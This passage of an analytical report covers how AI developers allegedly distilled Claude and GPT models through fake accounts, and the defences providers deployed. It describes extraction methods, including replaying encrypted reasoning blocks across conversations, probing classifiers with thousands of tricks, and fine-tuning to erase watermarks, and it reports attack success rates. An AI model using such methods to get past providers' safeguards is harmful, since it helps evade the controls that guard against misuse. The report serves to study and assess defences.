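If a provider misses the traffic, it can still examine the rival's model after release. One approach is to watermark its own answers in advance. A model often has several equally good choices for its next word and picks one at random. A watermark instead makes that choice using a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark. A model trained on enough watermarked text may pick up a faint preference for the same choices.

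In one common scheme, the key divides the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list, and the teacher favours green ones. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for whether a student has learned this preference. Suppose green tokens should make up a share γ of an unrelated model's choices, but they make up a larger share g of the suspect model's n choices. The probability of an excess this large by chance is at most exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

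With 10,000 choices and an expected share of 50%, a green-token share of 51% would be weak evidence, since the formula gives about 14%. At 52%, it gives about 0.03%. A slight preference for green tokens can therefore become strong evidence if the provider collects enough text from the suspect.

A stronger preference for green tokens is easier to detect but makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by favouring mainly the green tokens that a student is likely to choose anyway. At the same level of accuracy on school mathematics problems, their method lowered the test's p-value from 0.09, which is usually considered inconclusive, to 0.01, which is fairly convincing.

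*TextSeal* (2026) found that a watermark could pass into a student model without significantly reducing what the student learned. Its test for the watermark used the original training texts and the student's prediction at each word. A provider could run the same test on a Chinese model whose weights are public, but only if it had kept the answers it sent to the suspected accounts.

The method in *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta, 2026) needs only the suspect model's answers. The researchers ask the model questions in one subject, then calculate how training on its answers would change a small reference model. They compare this change with the one that the teacher's watermarked answers would cause, and repeat the comparison with 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used. If the real key gives a closer match than every decoy, the probability that this happened by chance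 is one in 1,000.

In tests on 1,200 student models with up to 8.2 billion weights, the method identified 79% of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. When the watermark depended on the preceding three tokens instead of one, the figures were 45% and 1.3%.

Several of their results suggest the test could fail on a real rival. When 10% or less of the training examples carried the watermark, the test did no better than chance, at least with the three-token version. A developer that mixes Claude's answers with plenty of other material could easily fall below that level. Further reinforcement learning left the watermark detectable, but further fine-tuning on general reasoning text made it undetectable from the model's answers. The test questions also have to match the subject the student was trained on. Almost none of the students trained on mathematics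 were identified when the questions were about code.

A positive result would be strong evidence that a model had trained on the teacher's text. But a model that had trained on it could still test negative, because finished models go through the kinds of mixing and further training that weakened the signal.

### Claude's watermark came too late for the known campaigns

In August 2026 Anthropic said that future Claude models would watermark their text. The campaigns it has described took place before then, so answers collected in them should carry no watermark, and a watermark test cannot confirm or refute Anthropic's account.

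Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) presents the watermark as a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and does not mention distillation. The watermark does not identify which customer received the text. It is also sparse in short or factual answers and in code, where changing a word may break the program. Coding was one of the main targets of the alleged campaigns. A developer that uses Claude only to grade its student model's work would receive scores, which have almost no room for a watermark.

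Claude's watermark uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. In tests by Chang and colleagues, a SynthID watermark was fairly easy to detect in student models trained on mathematics. Even with the three-token version, they identified 78% of 50 student models at a 0.1% false positive rate. Claude's watermark could therefore help against future copying, though Anthropic has published no test of it in a student model.

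Watermark coverage is still uneven. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several older models, including Opus 4.6, whose output may not carry the watermark reliably in every configuration. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), OpenAI's watermarking efforts in August focused on images and audio. These tests would find no watermark signal in a model trained on unmarked text from OpenAI.

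### Style as evidence of copying

Without a watermark, investigators have to look for traits that a student model has learned from its teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that comparing the wording of the two models' answers was not reliable enough. Grammatical patterns, such as recurring sequences of adjectives and nouns, worked better. They identified the right teacher well above the 20% rate expected by chance, but were still often wrong.

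*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) also found that students reproduced their teachers' grammatical patterns, even after obvious formatting marks were removed. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) examined students' reasoning steps, and its method could to some extent recognise a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. In both studies, the researchers already knew which model was the teacher.

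Such methods are harder to apply to a real dispute. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) examined R1 and ranked OpenAI's o1 among its most likely teachers, along with an early reasoning model from Alibaba. This fits OpenAI's suspicions, but the same method also suggested that OpenAI's own GPT-OSS might have learned from a family of models that included R1. The GPT-OSS test used the much older GPT-2 as its point of comparison, which the paper described as unreliable. It described all these results as preliminary.

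In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies. They showed the texts one at a time to several frontier models and asked who wrote each one, without giving a list of candidates. The three most accurate, two Claude models and one Gemini model, correctly named the company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

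All three attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, MiniMax's M3 and xAI's Grok 4.7 to OpenAI's GPT. The Kimi K3 result is consistent with the American agencies' claim that Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, and the Grok 4.7 result is consistent with Elon Musk's testimony about xAI.

A simpler explanation for some of these mistakes is that a model that has never encountered Kimi K3 may just name a company it knows. The three models correctly identified only 12% to 35% of the texts from the eight companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The strongest, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot's, but it had had more opportunity to learn about that older model.

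Desai and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by examining the reasons the models gave. For most texts wrongly attributed to Claude, the models mentioned few of Claude's distinctive habits, as expected if they were guessing. But for texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all three models cited the same dry wit that they cited in Claude's writing, and one or another also cited Claude's habit of ending on a quotation or putting spaces around dashes. They mentioned these traits much less often for earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

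This makes it fairly likely that text from Claude influenced both models, but it does not show how the text reached them. Moonshot could have collected it through false accounts, bought it from a reseller, or found it on public websites. Zhipu's model could have learned some of the style from another company's model that had learned it from Claude.

Style may also reveal little about the skills that matter most commercially. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, yet the next version, Qwen3.8 Max, writes more like GPT. Alibaba may have stopped using Claude's answers, or it may have used them mainly for coding and reasoning and taken its prose style from elsewhere, and comparing short stories cannot show which.

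## Limits that providers have deployed and their measured effects

Providers also try to block copying while it is happening, because evidence from a rival's finished model comes too late to stop it. They verify customers' identities, track how much each one uses, hide the models' reasoning and close accounts that try to extract it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results since October 2026, but almost all of their numbers concern reasoning traces.

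### Checks on customers

Identity verification makes each extra account more expensive, which slows an account pool more than a per-account cap does. Anthropic began checking identity documents in April 2026. OpenAI tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026).

Providers sometimes require customers to be organisations rather than individuals. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives security specialists a model with safeguards adapted to defensive work. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that individuals would lose API access to it on 20 November unless they moved to a business account. OpenAI made that change because of hacking, not distillation. Like that rule, a similar one for ordinary API access could exclude independent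 researchers who have no company, while fraudsters could get around it by registering one.

Verification also fails when a customer with genuine documents sells their login, or when someone uses a stolen API key without going through the check. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how many fake accounts its checks stop.

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their rules in November, which gives them clearer grounds for closing accounts. *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reported that Anthropic now forbids customers to profit from personal accounts or to get paid features with fake payment details. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, go further than its earlier ban on building competing models. According to Infobae, customers may not use OpenAI's models to write training tasks, score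 answers or filter data for an alternative model, even on someone else's behalf. A provider would still have to recognise requests to score answers for this purpose, which can look like any company's quality checks.

### Watching for heavy use

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually high use relative to their price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These checks need only usage figures, so a provider can run them without reading users' prompts.

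Comparing an account's usage with its price should catch a careless reseller, since a fully used $200 Claude plan yields tokens worth about 40 times its price. But a reseller could use only half the allowance and sell those $4,000 worth of tokens at one yuan per dollar. That would bring in about $570, for a profit of $370 after paying for the plan. A programmer who runs coding agents all day might legitimately use as many tokens.

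Heavy traffic from a new account is also an ambiguous sign, because a start-up that moves its product to Claude from another provider will send all its traffic from the first day. Providers should probably question such an account or limit it temporarily before banning it. Operators who spread a campaign across many accounts will not trigger this check, since the average account in Alibaba's alleged spring campaign made only 26 exchanges a day.

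### Hiding the reasoning and tying it down

Google once showed customers the reasoning of its Gemini models but soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation, as Interconnects noted. Hidden reasoning can still leave the provider's servers in encrypted form. A model working on a long task needs its earlier reasoning at the next step, which is presumably why OpenAI sends customers encrypted blocks of it. The operators of the July campaign exploited these blocks by moving them from one conversation to another and then getting a model to write out the reasoning they contained.

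Since then, the companies have restricted where a reasoning block will work. With its GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, OpenAI ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If the customer changes an earlier message, OpenAI's system discards all later reasoning. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the newer models' reasoning.

KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes several similar rules at Anthropic. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts opened since 31 August cannot change certain parts of the earlier conversation. Older Claude models cannot read the newer models' reasoning traces. The cutoff date is probably a weakness, because a fake account opened before 31 August can still edit those parts of the conversation.

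OpenAI's new rule also affects honest developers, who often edit conversations. When a coding agent has worked for hours and accumulated more text than the model can handle, its software replaces old messages with a summary or shortens a long error log. Under the rule, these edits make the model lose its reasoning and think again. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that developers may face higher costs and slower, sometimes worse answers. OpenAI recommends adding to the conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening a conversation while keeping the later reasoning.

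Hiding reasoning also disadvantages people who run agents. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argued that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them because they often give the first sign that an agent is going wrong, though he granted that the reasoning is not always reliable. A summary may show that an agent has misunderstood its task, but it could also omit the step where the mistake began.

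### Classifiers that read each request

Restrictions on the encrypted blocks do not stop a customer from asking the model directly for its reasoning, so both companies also use classifiers. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse such requests, and checks incoming text with one classifier and outgoing text with another. The second classifier also checks the data that a model sends to outside tools. Otherwise, a model could omit its reasoning from the answer but include it in a search query, for example, that the customer's software can read.

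Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier. In a typical two-stage design, a fast program examines every request, and a slower, more accurate one examines only the requests that the first one flags. If, for example, the first program wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirms 5% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.1%. Anthropic says its own rate is below 0.1%.

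Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests is noticeable when an agent makes many requests per task. If a task takes 50 requests and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, about one task in twenty will be interrupted. In practice the errors would probably cluster. Most customers would never see one, but a developer whose program routinely asks the model to explain its steps could see many, and an average over all traffic would not show how often that developer's requests are wrongly blocked.

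OpenAI's November account of its defences gives no false positive rate, according to 日本時事新聞, so its customers cannot tell how often the new filters block ordinary work.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, said early evidence suggested a reduction of about 90% to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. The measure is the number of reasoning tokens they extract, which Anthropic said was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reported that the amount was too small to measure on some days.

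The comparison is between Anthropic's platform before and after it introduced the classifier. This is better evidence than a laboratory test because it involved real people who wanted the data. However, campaigns come in bursts. Zhipu's alleged extraction lasted ten days, and usage could drop after such a burst partly because the customer had finished. A reduction that lasted several months, while Chinese developers were building new models, would be more convincing.

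Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the measured drop may overstate the real one. Suppose it detected 90% of the extracted tokens before the change and only 30% afterwards, because the remaining distillers were the ones who had learned to avoid its filters. A measured drop of 90% would be a real drop of 70%, and a measured drop of 99% would be a real drop of 97%. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much it misses. However, outside testers helped look for ways around the classifier, and Anthropic fixed the ones they found.

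The 99% figure is little evidence of any change in the other uses of Claude described earlier, such as grading a student's work, which need no reasoning traces. Most requests forwarded from Moonshot's or DeepSeek's customers would also need only ordinary answers. The number of extracted reasoning tokens would still fall by 99% if distillers stopped seeking traces and bought more of Claude's other output.

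The classifier did not cover every model either. In October it ran on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, according to KultureGeek. That list omits Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which Alibaba and Zhipu allegedly targeted. Anthropic plans to add the classifier to future models that are capable enough for rivals to want to distill them. Until the older models are retired or protected, some companies can still benefit from training on their outputs.

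Even a large percentage reduction can leave a useful dataset. A developer that had been collecting 100,000 full traces a month would still get 10,000 after a 90% cut, as many as Zhang and colleagues used to improve their small student model. After a 99% cut it would get 1,000, the size of the dataset in *s1*. A frontier developer would gain less from either set, but the first examples help the most, so a cut in volume reduces the harm by a smaller percentage.

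Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and it has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past its new defences, according to CNN Chile. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that the company does not know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

### What OpenAI measured

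OpenAI tested its safeguards by using six models as automated attackers. The attackers had only the information an outside customer would have, and changed their methods according to the answers they received. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on 20 November, reports the average success rate of their attempts to make a model reveal its protected reasoning.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
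|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker will choose whichever method works best, so the highest success rate in the table matters more than the first row, although the first row has received most of the attention. The highest rate fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a 60-fold reduction. If each attempt were a single request costing nine cents, a successful extraction would have cost about 17 cents before and would cost $10 now. The cost of ten thousand traces would rise from $1,700 to about $100,000. A large company could still afford that, but it would also have to make more than a million attempts without losing its accounts.

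This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but real attackers would try to improve their chances. One laboratory tested Claude with 12,000 requests, each using a different trick, according to CNN Chile. If 0.9% of them worked, the laboratory would have 108 tricks it could reuse. The average success rate therefore matters less than how quickly the provider notices a working method and blocks it. OpenAI recommends that developers keep every successful attack and test it again whenever they update their defences.

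The two columns also compare different models, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-6.2 rather than its filters. OpenAI is adding some of the new protections to GPT-6 Astra, which could help separate the two effects if it publishes another test. For now, OpenAI's result cannot be ranked against Anthropic's, because OpenAI ran a known number of simulated attacks that may not reflect how real distillers will behave, while Anthropic observed real distillers but its count is uncertain.

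### How much the hidden reasoning protects

OpenAI also studied what a rival loses when it cannot get the full reasoning traces. It trained two copies of the same student model on an Astra-class teacher's work on programming and defensive security tasks, one with the full reasoning and the other with the summaries that customers get. After a light round of reinforcement learning for both, OpenAI tested them on SEC-bench Pro, a security test, and on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in programs such as browsers. The table gives their scores in per cent.

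| Test and stage | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Training on full reasoning helped in every row, but these scores come from the most thinking OpenAI allowed, equivalent to about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, at 18.0% compared with 13.6% for the one trained on full reasoning. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of hacking skills, and it plans to repeat the work with other students.

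Light reinforcement learning made a bigger difference than the traces. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on full traces had scored before it. A company with good training methods and only summaries could therefore end up ahead of a company with full traces and weaker methods.

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences failed after reinforcement learning, even though they had looked effective immediately after the student model trained on the teacher model's answers. Researchers usually test defences at that earlier point, but a real developer would carry on training. The study also found that material that is easy to get from current APIs improved a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. The researchers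 concluded that a defence probably won't work if customers can still reconstruct roughly how the model reasoned.

OpenAI's results are less discouraging, since the student trained on full traces kept a lead of 8 to 10 points when both students could think at length. The studies used different students and tasks, so both results may be right. Either way, cutting stolen traces by 99% would not necessarily cut what a rival can learn by the same amount. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences covering whole batches of requests could work better, but the provider would again have to find related accounts.

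### Bans, tighter caps and charges

Anthropic and OpenAI now act against whole networks. OpenAI said it had acted against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the pace had risen markedly over the summer. The increase could be due to better detection or to more false accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, but it says the proxy networks control hundreds of thousands. Some of those may be accounts at other companies, or ones Anthropic had already closed.

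Anthropic's faster bans came within two hours of the start of a campaign, while earlier operations lasted weeks. The company did not publish an average. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, a campaign would still complete about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, fifteen times as many as in Lù and Reddy's training set. A campaign that starts slowly would complete far fewer, but Anthropic would probably take longer to notice it.

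Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract its models' reasoning. This affects ordinary customers much less than lowering the cap for everyone would, though an operator can still move the work to a new account.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks, even when Claude produces no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. If it charges the normal input price, 12,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $96 at Fable 5.2's rate, or $9,600 if each contained 100,000 tokens of conversation. Both sums are small for a company that trains frontier models, and an operator using a stolen card would not pay them.

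Some people who did nothing wrong will be charged. If 100 of every million requests are extraction attempts, a false positive rate of 0.1% means blocking about 1,000 legitimate requests and at most 100 extraction attempts. If extraction makes up 1% of traffic, most of the charges go to people attempting it. Anthropic applies the rule only where it believes its error rate is below 0.1%, but it has not said what share of the blocked requests are legitimate. Automatically refunding people who appeal successfully would remove most of the unfairness, since each charge is small.

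Anthropic says its defences also turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Two trillion tokens, the least that "trillions" could mean, would cost $16 million to $80 million at Fable 5.2's standard prices, depending on how much was output. Two trillion is also five times Lambert's highest estimate of the tokens used in the three campaigns disclosed in February combined. But the traffic probably included resold access for ordinary programming, so it does not measure how much training data rivals lost.

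### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

When a provider blocks a request, the sender learns that the provider has noticed. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, so that a student model gains less from them. The measures that Anthropic and OpenAI described this autumn instead block requests, withhold reasoning or close accounts.

A provider could score each account and send altered answers once the score passed a threshold. An altered answer might be correct but leave out the steps that a student model learns from, or it might contain a small mistake, such as code that fails on an unusual input. Because collection would continue as normal, the rival developer might spend weeks of computing time training on the answers before discovering that the student model had hardly improved.

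The agencies say that Chinese developers already check for altered answers. A developer can include questions with known answers and compare the results with those from another route to the same model. If the model normally gets 95 out of 100 right and one group of accounts gets 85, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Altering only 2% of answers would be much harder to detect but would also do less damage. Developers already discard code that does not run, so many deliberate errors would never reach the student model.

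The remaining mistakes are ones that nobody can check automatically, and an honest customer is no better able to detect them than a distiller is. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the better of the two detectors correctly flagged 4,500 accounts that belonged to a pool and wrongly flagged 995 others. Those 995 customers could complain or go elsewhere if the provider banned them, but if it secretly gave them worse answers, they would keep using those answers in contracts, medical summaries or software and would have no reason to appeal.

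Even correctly flagged accounts may carry requests from a reseller's other customers. In the cases of Moonshot and DeepSeek, altered answers could have reached people who had asked Kimi or DeepSeek a question, did not know that Claude was involved, and had broken no agreement with Anthropic.

Leaving out some of the explanation is easier to defend than inserting errors, because the customer still gets a correct answer. A provider that does either would be wise to disclose it in its terms. Otherwise, customers may wonder whether any poor answer was deliberate, and auditors who compare resellers with the official API may blame a reseller for changes the provider made.

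### Why the traffic moves elsewhere

A developer that wants reasoning traces can usually get them from several providers. Suppose a usable trace costs 20 cents from one provider and 30 cents from another. If the first provider's defences raise its price a hundredfold, to $20, the developer switches to the second provider and its cost per trace rises by only half.

Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3, found that the safeguards were spoiling its attempts, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another laboratory. A US government centre later judged GLM-5.3 more capable at hacking than any other open-weight model released by then. Fable's reasoning might have made GLM-5.3 better still, but Fable's safeguards did not stop Zhipu from building a strong model.

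One model cannot fully replace another, so a defence can still deny a rival the particular skill it wanted. Distillers may also move to open models, which would be a success for the provider. But a provider that turns distillers away loses their money and shares the benefit of slower copying with its competitors. A smaller provider, or one whose models are copied less often, has less reason to accept that loss. Anthropic therefore asked other developers and platforms to make the same effort.

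### What the companies share

Providers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a mechanism there to coordinate against unauthorised distillation, according to Fudan University (2026). OpenAI gave its findings on the July campaign to the government and, through the forum, to other developers. OpenAI also shares indicators of compromise with other model providers. These are details, such as a network address, that help to recognise the same operator elsewhere.

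Sharing of this kind can help a provider shut down a campaign sooner after it moves from another provider. The shared indicators lose value quickly because operators replace addresses and cards. Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly connects a customer to a pool, that customer could lose access to all three without knowing which company made the mistake. A provider that receives an indicator should therefore look for evidence in its own records before it closes an account.

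Cloud platforms and aggregators matter just as much, since a model's developer may see little of their traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Anthropic's November policy covers people who reach Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller, but on some clouds only the platform can see whether they comply. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic wants closer cooperation with the clouds. The published results do not show how far that cooperation has gone, because the 90% to 99% reduction applies to Anthropic's own platform.

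EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that since 20 November, OpenAI has had to review and approve any service, such as an aggregator, before it can give others direct access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could make approval depend on the aggregator knowing its customers or acting on warnings. Applications that only use a model for their own features don't need approval. OpenAI needs this exception to avoid reviewing thousands of ordinary products, but it also gives resellers a reason to present themselves as applications.

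### Privacy and zero data retention

Some of these defences work without storing conversations. A classifier can read a request while the model answers it, without keeping a copy. A provider can also tie reasoning to a conversation by putting a short fingerprint of the earlier messages inside the encrypted block. When the block returns, the server checks whether the fingerprint still matches those messages.

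Zero data retention makes a network of accounts harder to find. The links between accounts may appear only after weeks, when an investigator compares prompts that looked harmless individually, and under zero data retention those prompts aren't stored. The provider still has each account's payments and token counts, and it can count how often the classifier flagged the account. That may be enough to justify questioning the customer, but it is hardly enough to show what the model's answers were for.

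Abolishing zero data retention would expose hospitals, law firms and others who have good reasons for it. Providers could instead offer it only to organisations whose identity and business they have checked. If a partner serves many customers of its own, its contract could require it to keep records for a short period and investigate when the provider reports an alarm. The conversations would then stay with a company the customer had chosen. This would have helped with the virus researchers' platform only if the partner that carried its traffic had been willing to investigate.

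Such burdens can affect some users more than others, as OpenAI's plans for Daybreak Blue show. The company told individual members that from 29 November it would train on their sessions even if they had turned training off, partly to strengthen its safeguards against misuse. Those sessions may contain unfixed software flaws. The rule did not apply to business customers or to sessions with zero data retention. After members objected, OpenAI promised them a way to opt out, according to Infobae.
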